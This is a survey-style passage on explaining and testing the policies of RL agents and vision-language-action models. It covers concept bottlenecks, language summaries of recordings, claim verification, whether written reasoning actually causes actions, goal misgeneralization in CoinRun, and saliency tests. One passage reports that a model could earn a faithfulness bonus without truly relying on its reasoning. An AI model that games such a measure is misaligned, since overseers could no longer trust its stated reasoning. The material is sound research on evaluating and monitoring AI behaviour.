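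*Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) proposes a simpler measure, which is how often the output stays the same without the bypass. For an agent, this would be the share of steps at which it chooses the same action without the bypass. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) randomly switches off the bypass during training to encourage the model to rely on its concepts.

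Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete. A strict bird classifier with only 22 concepts was 47.6% accurate, while a second model with 500 extra unlabelled numbers reached 73.3%. An additional training loss penalised the second model for wrong answers when given the true concepts, and correcting its concepts then improved its accuracy. The two models shared an average of 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs for each species, compared with 4.5 for two strict models trained with different seeds.

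Espinosa Zarlenga sees no good reason to choose the strict model over the more accurate one. That is reasonable if the aim is to identify birds, but a strict model has an advantage for someone studying its decisions, because its concept values account for all its choices, including the bad ones. Comparing the top five weights also leaves out the other 517 inputs, which together could matter a great deal.

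### A readable tree that selects opaque skills

Other agents choose a skill instead of predicting a set of concepts. Wen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SkillTree*, trained simulated robot arms in three stages:

1. Cut recorded demonstrations into segments of ten steps and learn a table of 8 or 16 skills. A neural network turns the current state and a skill into movements.
2. Use reinforcement learning to train a "soft" decision tree, whose branches are probabilities, to choose a skill every ten steps.
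3. Run the agent, keep the more successful runs, and train an ordinary decision tree to copy its choices.

The table gives the average number of subtasks completed, out of four for the kitchen and CALVIN tasks. The neural policies also use learned skills, but a neural network selects them.

| Task | Neural, continuous skills | Neural, discrete skills | Soft tree | Final tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
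| Kitchen, first set | 3.08 | 2.97 | 2.90 | 3.25 |
| Kitchen, second set | 2.82 | 2.04 | 2.58 | 2.62 |
| CALVIN | 2.80 | 2.10 | 1.90 | 3.00 |
| Office | 1.48 | 1.69 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The final tree did about as well as the neural policies, and many of the differences between them are small compared with the variation in the results. It has 64 endpoints, but a version with at most eight still completed 3.03 subtasks in the first kitchen task. The final tree controls the robot, so its branches are the actual rule for selecting skills.

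However, the tree explains the robot's actions only with rules such as "object coordinate 10 was above 0.01, so it chose skill 7". To find out what each skill does, Wen and colleagues ran it on its own and recorded which subtasks it completed. Some of these results may not hold in normal use, where a skill can start from a state that another skill produced. The network that turns skill 7 into movements is as opaque as any other policy. A reader can therefore check exactly when the robot chooses a skill but has to investigate the skill itself with probes or recordings.

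### A state machine with a neural correction

Pan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies*, learn the phases of a task from demonstrations without labels. Their method, ENAP, groups similar observations into symbols and uses a recurrent network to summarise the history at each step. Similar histories become one phase, q, of a state machine. For each phase and symbol, the machine stores the average recorded action, a_base, and the likely next phases. A second network then adds a correction:

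â = a_base + r(q, o, a_base).

On real robots, ENAP stacked Lego bricks successfully in 88% of trials, compared with 59% for the unrestricted policy π0.5. It also did better at sorting objects (94% versus 76%) and hanging up a hanger (94% versus 65%). These percentages are consistent with as few as 17 trials per task. In simulation, ENAP inserted a peg in 63.2% of trials, compared with 51.6% for π0, an earlier model in the same family as π0.5.

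The correction r can bypass the state machine, because it depends on the full observation and the formula sets no limit on its size. It also affects which phase comes next. In a Lego task, the machine has two possible branches after "grasp", and the correction network moves the robot so that the resulting observation fits only one of them. The diagram shows both branches but not what decides between them. Testing the robot with the correction switched off would show how much of its behaviour the state machine produces by itself.

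After training, a language model named the phases based on typical examples, using names such as "hold". Different image encoders produced different machines for the same task, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the structure is sensitive to their settings. The phases are therefore one workable way to divide the task, and their names need the same checks as the names of any discovered skill.

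### When this route is available

Building in concepts requires control over training and, in most designs, a list of concepts before training starts. *CDE* (2025) notes this limitation in several earlier concept-based agents, although one of them, LICORICE, reduces the labelling work by getting labels from a vision-language model. The agent also needs enough concepts, and must predict them accurately enough, to learn at all, as Raman and colleagues found in pole balancing. SkillTree needs demonstrations, and its tree is poorly suited to camera images.

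None of this explains an agent that is already in use and can't be changed. ENAP can extract a state machine from a trained policy by reusing its image encoder, but the result is a new policy. When Pan and colleagues applied ENAP to FLOWER, a robot model, success on a five-step task rose from 90.6% to 96.8%, and on a harder one from 15.9% to 28.2%. But the new policy's state machine can't explain why FLOWER failed in runs where the new policy would have succeeded.

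## Describing a policy in words

A language model can describe an agent in a few sentences after reading recordings of its behaviour. Some agents also write down a plan before they act, which may look like the most direct description of the policy. Either text can be wrong about the policy, even though both are easy to read and believe.

### How SySLLM turns recordings into a summary

Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, introduced a method that needs only recordings of an agent, not access to its network. Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Words*, extended it to longer recordings. The method has five steps:

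1. Run the agent and record its observations, actions and rewards. The researchers used 50 episodes for each agent in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, and five for each agent in Crafter, a game of gathering and crafting.
2. Turn each step into text. A program with fixed rules writes captions such as "facing a locked door with a key to the left" for observations and "move forward" for actions.
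3. Put the captions into a prompt, along with general instructions, a description of the environment and the agent's task, and instructions for the output.
4. If the text is too long for the language model, split it up, summarise each part, and then summarise the summaries.
5. Generate several candidate summaries and choose one.

To choose, the method converts each candidate Tᵢ into a list of numbers φ(Tᵢ) that represents its meaning. It then finds the average of the K lists and each candidate's distance from it:

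c = (1/K) · Σᵢ φ(Tᵢ), dᵢ = ‖φ(Tᵢ) − c‖.

The 2025 version generated ten candidate summaries and took the fifth closest to the average. The researchers found that the closest summaries tended to be general, while the furthest contained more details about particular situations. The chosen summary is typical but not necessarily accurate, because any mistake shared by all ten candidates will also be in the chosen one.

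The captions limit the concepts available to the language model, so it can't find anything that depends on details they omit, such as colour. Summarising in stages may also remove rare behaviour, because an exception is lost if any round leaves it out.

Some of the resulting claims are specific. According to its summary, a MiniGrid agent with a three-by-three view followed the wall on its right, reacted only to nearby objects, and found and used keys and doors "efficiently". But the agent took 44 steps on average and failed in 23% of episodes, while an agent with a wider view took 20 steps and failed in 7%.

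### Comparison with expert summaries

To check the summaries, Admoni and colleagues recruited six graduate students with experience in reinforcement learning. Three of them watched a two-minute video of each agent and wrote their own summaries, following the same instructions as the language model. The researchers split all the summaries into single claims and compared the claims by hand. A full match scored 1, a partial match 0.5 and no match 0.

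Recall was the share of an expert's claims that also appeared in SySLLM's summary, and precision was the share of SySLLM's claims that the experts supported. Across eight agents, recall averaged 0.840 and precision averaged 0.839. Recall was lowest for the wide-view agent (0.69), and precision was lowest for an agent that dodged moving obstacles (0.77).

The researchers also used precision to check for invented claims. For example, all the experts rejected the claim that one agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". The researchers describe such inventions as minimal, but a precision of 0.84 means about a sixth of the content lacked support.

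The experts saw only a short video, so they might reject a true claim about rare behaviour. Their agreement is also better evidence that a summary is plausible than that it is faithful.

The researchers also compared some claims with performance figures. They took the wide-view agent's high success rate and short episodes as evidence that it turns towards the nearest key or door. But an agent that chose its route differently could have the same figures.

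### People preferred the text but did not identify agents better

In a study with 192 online participants, Admoni and colleagues compared SySLLM with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a method that selects video clips of important and varied moments. Participants first watched a two-minute video of an agent, then rated both kinds of summary. SySLLM got higher ratings on all eight measures of explanation quality, and 75.5% of participants preferred it.

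Participants then matched a summary to one of three short videos of different agents. They did better than chance with both kinds of summary, with no significant difference between the two. For the agent with the narrow view, participants who read text were more confident but not significantly more accurate.

One participant liked that the text explained why the agent seemed to turn at random. The recordings show that the agent turned, but the language model generated the reason, and the study did not test whether that reason was true.

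### An earlier test of language models as readers

*Mental Modeling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested more directly how well a language model understands an agent. In about 2,000 queries drawn from seven control tasks, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 were given a short history of states, actions and rewards and had to predict the agent's next action or the next state, or work backwards to the previous one.

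In MountainCar, which has three possible actions, the models predicted the agent's next action better than chance. They did worse on tasks with more complex states and actions. In Pendulum, where the action is a number, GPT-3.5 was right 56.8% of the time when it predicted the number itself and 39.2% when it had to choose a range. Longer histories usually improved accuracy up to a point, after which it levelled off or fell.

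Lu and colleagues concluded that language models could build a mental model of an agent only to some extent. The models they tested are several generations old, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

Another problem, which may be harder to solve with a better model, is that the person reviewing the models' answers judged what a sensible agent would do, which isn't always what this agent did. The researchers had also asked the models to judge whether a proposed action was the one the agent would take next. GPT-3.5's accuracy was 60% when a person reviewed these judgements and 67% when a program checked them against the agent's real actions. The researchers explain that the agent sometimes acted illogically, and the reviewer counted those actions as wrong.

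### Describing the game instead of the policy

A language model can guess from its knowledge of video games that the key agent fetches the key and then opens the door, so its summary might not be based on the recordings at all. SySLLM's prompt makes this more likely because it describes the agent's task. For example, one summary said that the agent opened the red door before the blue one, but the task required that order.

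*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case of this problem with classifiers that predict diabetes, credit risk and reoffending. A language model explained the classifiers' decisions without using any explanation tools. An evaluator, also a language model, then used each explanation to predict whether a change to the input would raise or lower the classifier's output. The evaluator was right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and it did worse with explanations from every method that examined the classifiers with tools.

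The researchers then removed each classifier's most important input and retrained it. For the reoffending classifier, the score without tools fell from 78% to 54%. The language model's general knowledge matched the original classifier but not the retrained one. Retraining may have changed the classifier in other ways, and the effect varied between datasets, so the researchers treat this test as a diagnostic rather than proof.

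SySLLM did distinguish some policies from ordinary play. Its summary of an agent that moved at random described a lack of structure and repeated opening and closing of doors. The recordings clearly influenced this summary, though the agent's low rewards and long episodes made its failure easy to recognise. It's harder to notice when an agent succeeds for an unexpected reason.

A useful control is to ask for one summary with the recordings and another without them. Claims that appear in both may be true, but they could have come from general knowledge. Recordings from a different agent would make a better control, because the prompt would otherwise be the same.

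### Drafting an explanation and testing its claims

Language models can also operate explanation tools. In *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a team of language-model agents matches a user's question to a suitable tool and explains the result in words. This makes the tools easier to use, but a language model can make an unreliable result sound convincing.

Kim, Mun and colleagues therefore add a verification stage in their method, Faithful Agentic XAI (FAX). It treats the first explanation as a draft:

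1. The language model plans what information it needs, runs the tools and writes a draft.
2. It splits the draft into claims that a test could contradict.
3. It records the evidence for each claim and marks any that rely on general knowledge, an unreliable tool or something inconsistent with the current state.
4. It tests each marked claim with up to three calls to trusted tools, then labels the claim corroborated, refuted or inconclusive.
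5. It writes the final answer. Corroborated claims can stay, refuted claims have to be removed or rewritten, and inconclusive claims must be left out or stated with uncertainty.

FAX uses two tools for verification because their results come from running the policy itself. State editing changes part of the state and reports the policy's new action. The counterfactual tool searches for a change that leads to a different action, and accepts one only if the policy does act differently. When drafting, but not when verifying, FAX can also use SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a decision, and a tool that picks out important moments in an episode.

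Suppose the draft explanation is that an agent is making a stone pickaxe to gather iron. The language model can remove the iron from the state and run the policy again. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, FAX counts this as evidence against the explanation. But the agent might be making the pickaxe for iron it hasn't found yet. The test shows whether the visible iron affects the next action, which is narrower than the claim about the agent's goal.

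### The Crafter benchmark

To test FAX, the researchers trained three agents in Crafter with different rewards. One seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. The benchmark has 41 scenarios. Each combines an agent, a state and a question about why the agent acted as it did, what it would do if something changed, when it would take another action, or what it plans to do.

The faithfulness score measures a form of simulatability. An evaluator, also a language model, reads the explanation and writes five predictions, each giving a change to the state and the action the agent should then take. A program makes the changes and runs the agent, and the score is the share of predictions that match the agent's actual actions. The evaluator also rates how informative and fluent each explanation is.

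| Method | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool results without a language model | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools, no verification | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| The same, with general reflection on the draft | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Verification raised the score from 0.17 to 0.46, while reflection, which asks the model to reconsider its draft without testing it, made almost no difference. The improvement was largest for "why" questions, where the score rose from 0.13 to 0.54. Starting from identical drafts, FAX scored 0.22 higher than reflection on average and did better in 34 of the 41 scenarios. Fluency was nearly the same with and without verification, so it did not indicate which explanations were correct.

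A score of 0.46 doesn't mean that 46% of the statements were true. The tests are based on each explanation's claims, so simple claims may lead to easier tests. FAX edits states while writing its explanations, and the benchmark also edits states to score them. An explanation could therefore score well by reporting the results of FAX's edits, without giving a good general account of the policy. The researchers note that they had no control method that made as many extra queries without targeting particular claims. They also didn't test whether the explanations help people, and they used the same language model to write and evaluate them.

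Each question used about 39,000 tokens with verification, compared with 15,000 without it. Verification also requires running the policy on edited states, so it can't be done with recordings alone.

### Why an agent's stated plan need not cause its action

Some vision-language-action models write out their reasoning before they move. If o is the observation, z the text and a the action, the probability of writing z and then taking action a is

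π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) · π(a | z, o).

The last term depends on both the text and the observation, so the policy can choose its action from the image and ignore the text. For example, the image may lead to both the words "pick up the cheese" and a movement towards the cheese, in which case the words would match the action every time without causing it.

In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this by making two models' reasoning more accurate without changing their weights. A separate network predicted whether partly written reasoning would turn out correct, and steered the models' choice of words when an error looked likely. Another language model judged whether the finished reasoning was correct.

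For Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model, steering raised the share of correct reasoning from 75.9% to 90.0%. In a set of difficult simulated drives, the collision rate fell by 30.4%. In one scene, the model was turning left and the left-turn arrow was yellow, but it had planned to continue because the light for traffic going straight was green. With the corrected text, it slowed to stop.

For DeepThinkVLA, a robot-arm model, the share of correct statements about whether the robot was holding an object rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, but its success over 1,509 episodes hardly changed. One statement, that the robot had already grasped some cream cheese, was false, but correcting it made little difference to the robot's movements.

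Text can still influence DeepThinkVLA. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), researchers gave the model corrupted instructions but replaced its reasoning with text it had generated for the correct ones. This recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate. There, the text was the only source of the correct goal. In Karnik and colleagues' tests, the robot still had the right instruction and its camera images, which may be why correcting the text made so little difference. Evidence that stated reasoning affects one kind of decision may therefore not apply to another, even in the same model.

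### Two definitions of faithful reasoning

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026) defines two kinds of faithfulness for driving models. In the paper's set-up, the model writes a scene description z₁, a justification z₂ and a planned manoeuvre z₃, such as "turn right", before producing a trajectory a.

Reasoning is mechanistically faithful if the action depends on the observation only through this text. For the last stage, this means that

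p(a | do(z₃ = z₃′), o, z₁, z₂) = p(a | z₃′),

where "do" means that someone overwrites the planned manoeuvre with z₃′. If the text says "keep lane" and a researcher changes it to "turn right", the car should turn right, even if the image suggests staying in the lane. Read literally, this is stricter than any useful driving model could satisfy, because "turn right" doesn't contain the exact shape of the road.

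Behavioural faithfulness only requires the recorded text and action to be consistent. Foutter and colleagues check five pairs and give each a value R of 1 if it is consistent and 0 if it isn't:

F = R(o, z₁) · R(z₁, z₂) · R(z₂, z₃) · R(z₃, a) · R(z₂, a).

A trace therefore passes only if all five pairs are consistent. The researchers prove that a mechanistically faithful model would always pass if the checks were perfect. But a model can also pass by choosing its trajectory from the image and writing a matching justification, so passing does not prove mechanistic faithfulness.

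### Training on the consistency checks

The researchers turned the five checks into a training reward. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to label examples as consistent or inconsistent, then trained a smaller model, Pinocchio, to do the same labelling. In a sample of 100 traces, Gemini's labels matched the majority label of four human annotators 87–95% of the time, depending on the check. The researchers then trained a driving model with a reward that combined Pinocchio's labels with the accuracy of the trajectory.

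The table compares this model with one trained to reduce trajectory error and one rewarded for reasoning that matched an expert's. The results come from about 20,000 driving scenes in Germany, while the training scenes were from the United States.

| Check passed | Trajectory error | Match with expert reasoning | Pinocchio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image and scene description | 51.7% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
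| Scene description and justification | 72.7% | 89.9% | 86.4% |
| Justification and manoeuvre | 95.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Manoeuvre and trajectory | 73.6% | 78.3% | 82.5% |
| Justification and trajectory | 59.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| All five | 43.4% | 57.5% | 61.4% |
| Average trajectory error | 4.17 | 4.28 | 4.32 |

Pinocchio had the highest overall consistency, though its trajectory error was about 4% higher than that of the model trained only to reduce that error. Its advantage came from the two checks that involve the trajectory. On the check between the image and the scene description, it did worse than the model trained to match expert reasoning, so its text more often described the scene wrongly. The researchers used Gemini to judge consistency, and Gemini's judgments had also shaped Pinocchio.

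The researchers then added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 images. They counted how often a model both recognised the hazard in its text and drove accordingly. The Pinocchio-trained model did this in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. The paper reports this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is about five scenes instead of three. These results don't show that the text caused the trajectory. Testing that would require overwriting the text and observing how the car then drives.

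### When rewarding dependence on reasoning changes little

Another approach is to reward a model directly when its decision depends on its reasoning. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) tried this with Qwen3-8B, a language model that can answer with or without writing its reasoning first. At each point in a group conversation, the model had to decide whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking was the right choice about 13% of the time.

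Their reward was

r = 1[decision correct] · (1 + 0.3 · dep),

where dep is 1 if the model makes a different decision when its reasoning is cut short, and 0 otherwise. The model therefore got a bonus for correct decisions that changed when part of the reasoning was missing.

This measure has a flaw that showed up even before training. Without proper reasoning, the original model almost always chose to speak, so disturbing the text pushed it towards speaking, regardless of what the text had said. Cutting the reasoning in half changed 27.7% of the model's decisions, but these changes don't necessarily show that it relied on the missing half. Replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. The difference between the two figures, 12.6 percentage points, is the better measure of how much the content mattered.

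The reward did not increase this difference. The difference was 8.0, 11.0 and 6.3 points in three training runs with the bonus, and 4.6, −7.0 and 11.0 points in three runs that rewarded only accuracy. Results varied more between runs with the same reward than between the two rewards, so comparing a single run of each could have suggested an effect that wasn't there. Decision quality also stayed about the same. Mendi and Bent suggest that the model could earn the bonus by depending more on the presence of some reasoning, without depending more on its content.

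The original model's reasoning did contribute to its decision, though. Before the model started writing its reasoning, probes could predict the decision only slightly better than a classifier that used the conversation text (AUROC 0.66 compared with 0.63). The probes' AUROC stayed near that level until three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, then rose to 0.98 by the end. The model may have written down its conclusion by then, so the late probe could partly be picking up on that text.

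Asking a model for its reasoning can also change the policy being explained. A version trained to answer directly had a macro F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.54 for the original model with reasoning. When the researchers made the direct version write its reasoning, its score fell to 0.37. A plan the network writes while reasoning is therefore poor evidence of how it decides when it answers directly.

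### What a good written description contains

A description is easier to check if it gives its scope, exceptions, confidence and evidence. For the 1,000 runs of the key agent, it might read:

"In 1,000 levels where the key was the only red object, the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the exit in 684 runs. It never got the key in 100 runs. In another 180 it got the key but never opened the door, and in 36 it opened the door but didn't reach the exit. We don't know why these runs failed. We expect similar results in new levels of this kind, but we haven't tested whether the agent recognises the key by its shape or its colour."

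The first sentence gives the scope, so that the reader does not assume the agent will fetch a blue key. The counts show how common the exceptions are, whereas SySLLM's summaries often use words such as "consistently" and "occasionally". The description also makes no claim about the agent's purpose.

Confidence in each claim should depend on the kind of evidence behind it, not on how fluently a language model states it. The prediction about similar levels rests on many recordings, while a claim about colour would have no evidence yet. Each claim should link to its evidence, such as the run numbers of the 180 attempts that stopped at the door or the result of editing a state. FAX's verification report already provides much of this, listing each claim with its original evidence, the test and the result. If the description includes the agent's own stated plan, it should include whether anyone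 has changed that text and seen the agent act differently.

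## Testing whether a description is faithful

We can test a description of an agent only if some possible result would count against it. "It fetches the key" is testable because a level in which the agent walks past the key would contradict it. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) discuss the claim that an Atari agent noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy, and point out that it is unclear how anyone could falsify a claim about "misunderstanding".

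A full test has five steps:

1. Write down what the description predicts, and what would count as wrong, before looking at the test runs.
2. Score the predictions on new runs and compare the score with simple baselines.
3. Think of rival descriptions and run the agent in situations where they predict different behaviour.
4. Change one feature of the environment at a time and check whether the agent's behaviour changes as predicted.
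5. Repeat the test with controls, such as an untrained policy or shuffled labels.

| Step | What a good result supports |
|---|---|
| Predictions written in advance | Nobody adjusted the description to fit the test runs |
| New runs and baselines | The agent behaves this way in similar levels, and the description adds to what we could have guessed |
| Situations where rivals disagree | The description is better than those particular rivals |
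| Changes to one feature | The agent's choices depend on that feature in the situations tested |
| Controls | The result comes from this policy and not from the method of describing it |

Changing one feature at a time gives the most direct behavioural evidence of faithfulness. Researchers look for similar evidence inside the network by intervening on its activations.

### Predictions and baselines

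For the key agent, a prediction might be "in at least 90% of new levels, the agent will pick up the key before it touches any other object". The prediction should also specify which situations it covers. Kim and colleagues distinguish an explanation's precision (whether its predictions hold) from its generality (how much of the agent's behaviour it covers). The explanation "it opens the door when it has the key and is facing the door" could be right every time but apply to only one step in thirty.

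The test runs should come from levels that nobody used when writing the description. Holding back individual steps from the same runs isn't enough, because neighbouring steps are often almost identical.

A high score can still mean very little. The usual fidelity score, which *ReShap* also uses, takes no account of how easy the actions are to guess. Suppose 80% of an agent's steps are "move forward", and a description predicts 88% of its actions correctly. Always guessing "move forward" would be right 80% of the time. If A is the description's accuracy and B is the baseline's, the share of the gap that the description closes is

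G = (A − B) / (1 − B) = (0.88 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.40.

The description therefore closes only 40% of the gap between the baseline and perfect prediction. If a better baseline, such as guessing that the agent will repeat its last action, is right 85% of the time, the description closes only 20% of the gap.

The formula scores a description too low if the agent acts partly at random, because nobody could predict all of the agent's actions. Replacing the 1 in the denominator with the best achievable accuracy corrects for this. If the best achievable accuracy is 95%, the description closes 8/15, or 53%, of the gap between the 80% baseline and that maximum.

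### Situations where descriptions disagree

Suppose the key agent plays 200 levels, each with a blue key and a red ball, and goes to the ball first in 150 and the key first in 50. "Go to the red object" correctly predicts its first target in 75% of these levels and "fetch the key" in 25%, although both descriptions fitted the training levels equally well. The standard error of each percentage is about 3 percentage points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

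The 50 exceptions still need an explanation. Perhaps the key was on the way to the ball in 40 of them, while the ball was on the way to the key in 30 of the other 150 levels. Excluding those 70 levels, the agent would have gone to the ball first in 120 of the remaining 130, or 92%.

Langosco and colleagues made a similar exclusion when they offered their maze agent a yellow gem and a red line. They left out cases where the agent had to cross the line to reach the gem, but mention no matching exclusion for cases where the gem was in the way of the line. Testers should set such rules before seeing the results and apply them to both objects.

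Someone usually has to deliberately build levels that distinguish two descriptions. If 1% of ordinary levels do so, a random sample of 200 will contain about two of them. A description that is wrong in every such level but right elsewhere would still score about 99%.

It is harder to think of the rival descriptions. Langosco and colleagues' experiments suggest some candidates, because their agents followed a direction, location or colour, or pursued an intermediate step such as collecting keys. The researchers expect agents to learn substitutes that are simpler than the intended goal or that provide more frequent feedback.

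A policy that people can read may also suggest a rival description of what the agent learned. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent that learned to reach a goal in a small grid with lava. The agent's policy was a decision tree, and it showed that the agent only avoided stepping into lava and kept an empty space on its left, which made it follow the wall. These rules were enough to solve the training level. The researchers then built levels with the goal and the lava in other places to test whether the agent had learned to seek the goal.

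### CoinRun

The best-known real example comes from CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts on the left and has to reach a coin while avoiding obstacles and enemies. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The description "it goes to the coin" fit the agent's behaviour well on these levels, but when they put the coin in random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

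The agent sometimes hit the coin by accident, so as a baseline the researchers measured how often an agent would touch an invisible coin in the same places. The trained agent missed the real coin somewhat less often than this baseline predicted, which might suggest that the coin slightly influenced it. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper named after the game, warns against a similar conclusion about its own standard agent, which did 3.63% better than expected, because that agent may just have become better at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck.

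The descriptions "it moves right" and "it goes to the wall" both fit the agent's runs to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test which was faithful. The agent passed through the wall and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached it, which supports "it moves right".

The agent's critic, a part of the network that learns to estimate future reward during training, had learned a different substitute for the coin than the policy had. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. A method that groups states by their estimated value could therefore produce the description "it goes to the wall", which would be wrong about the policy.

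An agent can also fail in a new level because it no longer acts competently. Langosco and colleagues counted runs in which the agent died or got stuck separately from runs in which it reached the end without the coin. They proposed a statistical test of whether a run is more likely under a model of goal-seeking agents or one of simple rules that react to the nearest square. In a grid world, the test gave a 99.99% probability of goal-seeking to runs that headed for the wrong place, and 6.7% to runs that mostly wandered at random. The researchers had constructed these runs themselves, and they note that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

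### How much variety in training is enough?

We might accept the description "it goes to the coin" if the coin's position varied across training levels, but the amount of variation matters. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the original result, then trained an agent with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level. That agent learned to find coins anywhere.

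Other games need more variation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tested three grid worlds, varying the share of training levels that distinguish the intended goal from a substitute. With standard training, agents followed the substitute goal until that share reached about 10% in two of the worlds and about 1% in the third. The researchers prove that this can happen whenever the share is no larger than the gap that training allows between a policy's return and the best possible return, with returns on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, if training accepts any policy within 0.02 of the best return, an agent could follow the wrong goal in 2% of levels and still be accepted.

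Their alternative is to train on levels with high regret, where the agent's return falls far short of the best possible. These are often distinguishing levels, so a similar search could help testers find cases that contradict a description. The search could miss such cases if it estimates the best possible return poorly. In the keys-and-chests game, one version of the search did worse than standard training for this reason.

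The same study has a useful way to find where a description stops being true. The researchers moved the cheese to 122 different positions in a maze, keeping the walls and the agent's starting position fixed. Some agents reached the cheese in only part of the maze. "It goes to the cheese" could describe such an agent well when the cheese is near the usual corner but poorly when it is elsewhere.

*CoinRun* reports that a method called ACE produced an agent that sought the coin correctly. This agent kept learning in the test levels, though without reward information. Langosco and colleagues' agent had no such opportunity, so the two results are hard to compare.

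### Changing the game to test saliency maps

Atrey and colleagues tested explanations based on saliency maps. Of the 90 papers they searched, 11 used these maps to make a total of 46 claims about agents. Forty of the claims were explanations of the agent's behaviour, but only three had further experimental support.

They recommend that every claim state which objects are salient, what representation the agent has therefore learned, and what behaviour results. They then tested three such claims in versions of Atari games that let them change the game's internal state. The resulting images follow the game's drawing rules, whereas a saliency method that blurs part of the screen can produce an image the game would never show.

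In Breakout, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A popular explanation of trained agents is that they make a tunnel through the bricks and aim at it, and saliency maps do highlight the tunnel. If the agent recognised tunnels, shifting the bricks sideways should have had little effect on the tunnel's saliency. But the tunnel became less salient when the bricks moved left and more salient when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern. These results undermine the maps as evidence for the explanation. They don't show whether the agent aims at tunnels, because the test measured saliency and not where the agent sent the ball.

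In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. The researchers suspected that the agent used the score to guide its route, so they changed the score in four ways, such as fixing it at one value or resetting it at irregular intervals. The changes reduced the agent's reward by varying amounts, which suggests that the score affected its choices. But the saliency of the score stayed much the same, and changes in saliency were only weakly correlated with changes in reward, so the saliency map can't explain why the agent behaved differently.

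The third claim was that the Amidar agent avoids nearby enemies, because they seem more salient than distant ones. For one of the five enemies, the recordings showed a modest negative correlation between distance and saliency (r = −0.28), which on its own could have seemed to support the claim. But when the researchers moved that enemy closer or further away, the correlation almost disappeared (r = −0.03). They conclude that distance has at best a very weak effect on saliency.

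Even a change to the game itself can be misleading. Atrey and colleagues call an intervention "fat-hand" if it accidentally alters other things that matter. For example, moving the key in the key-and-door game also changes the length of the route and perhaps which walls are in the way. Changing only the key's colour is a cleaner test of whether colour matters. Repeated changes are also a poor test of agents with memory, because earlier changes can affect how the agents react to later ones.

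### Controls

An untrained policy is a useful control because it has the same network design but no learned behaviour. Researchers should apply the whole method to it, including any step in which a person or a language model names the tasks. If the resulting description is still "it searches for the key", the method can describe an agent as pursuing a goal when it has none.

Swapping labels between runs tests whether a description depends on the details of each run. Suppose labels such as "fetching the key" help predict 70% of an agent's actions. We then give each run the labels from another run, keeping them in their original order. If the score only falls to 66%, most of the score comes from things that all runs share, such as fetching the key before opening the door.

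A test that changes the environment needs a control. If recolouring the key changes the agent's route, we should also recolour a patch of floor that is irrelevant according to the description. An agent that reacts to both changes may be sensitive to anything unfamiliar. Some edits produce states that don't make sense, and Kim and colleagues count tests based on such edits as inconclusive.

It is also worth repeating the test on agents trained with other random seeds, if available, to see whether the description applies to more than one agent.

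### Learning a causal model from perturbed runs

The tests so far depend on people thinking of the right feature to change. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) presents nonlinear targeted causal reduction (nTCR), which instead makes random changes to an agent's actions and learns which patterns in its runs affect its reward.

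At each step, a program adds a small random amount to the action the policy has chosen. It repeats the same series of changes, i, over many runs, because the runs also vary for other reasons. The method then learns two functions. One, τ, condenses all the states and actions of a run into a single number Z. The other, ω, condenses the series of changes into a number J. These numbers form a very small causal model of the total reward Y:

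Z = J + noise

Y = αZ + b + noise.

The changes shift Z, and Z in turn affects the reward. The method adjusts τ, ω, α and b so that the small model responds to the changes in the same way as the real agent and its environment. It does this by minimising

L = Eᵢ[D(P_run(Y, Z | i) ‖ P_model(Y, Z | ω(i)))],

where D measures how much the two probability distributions differ. For example, suppose ω gives one series of changes a J that is 2 higher than another's, and α is 3. The model predicts that average reward will be 6 higher. If it is only 1 higher in the real runs, Z is a poor summary of what matters and the loss will be large.

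A flexible τ could reduce the loss by giving Z an odd distribution with several peaks, which would be hard to interpret. The researchers therefore add a penalty that keeps Z close to a bell curve. To make τ readable, they build it from separate contributions for each variable at each time:

Z = Σ w · exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²).

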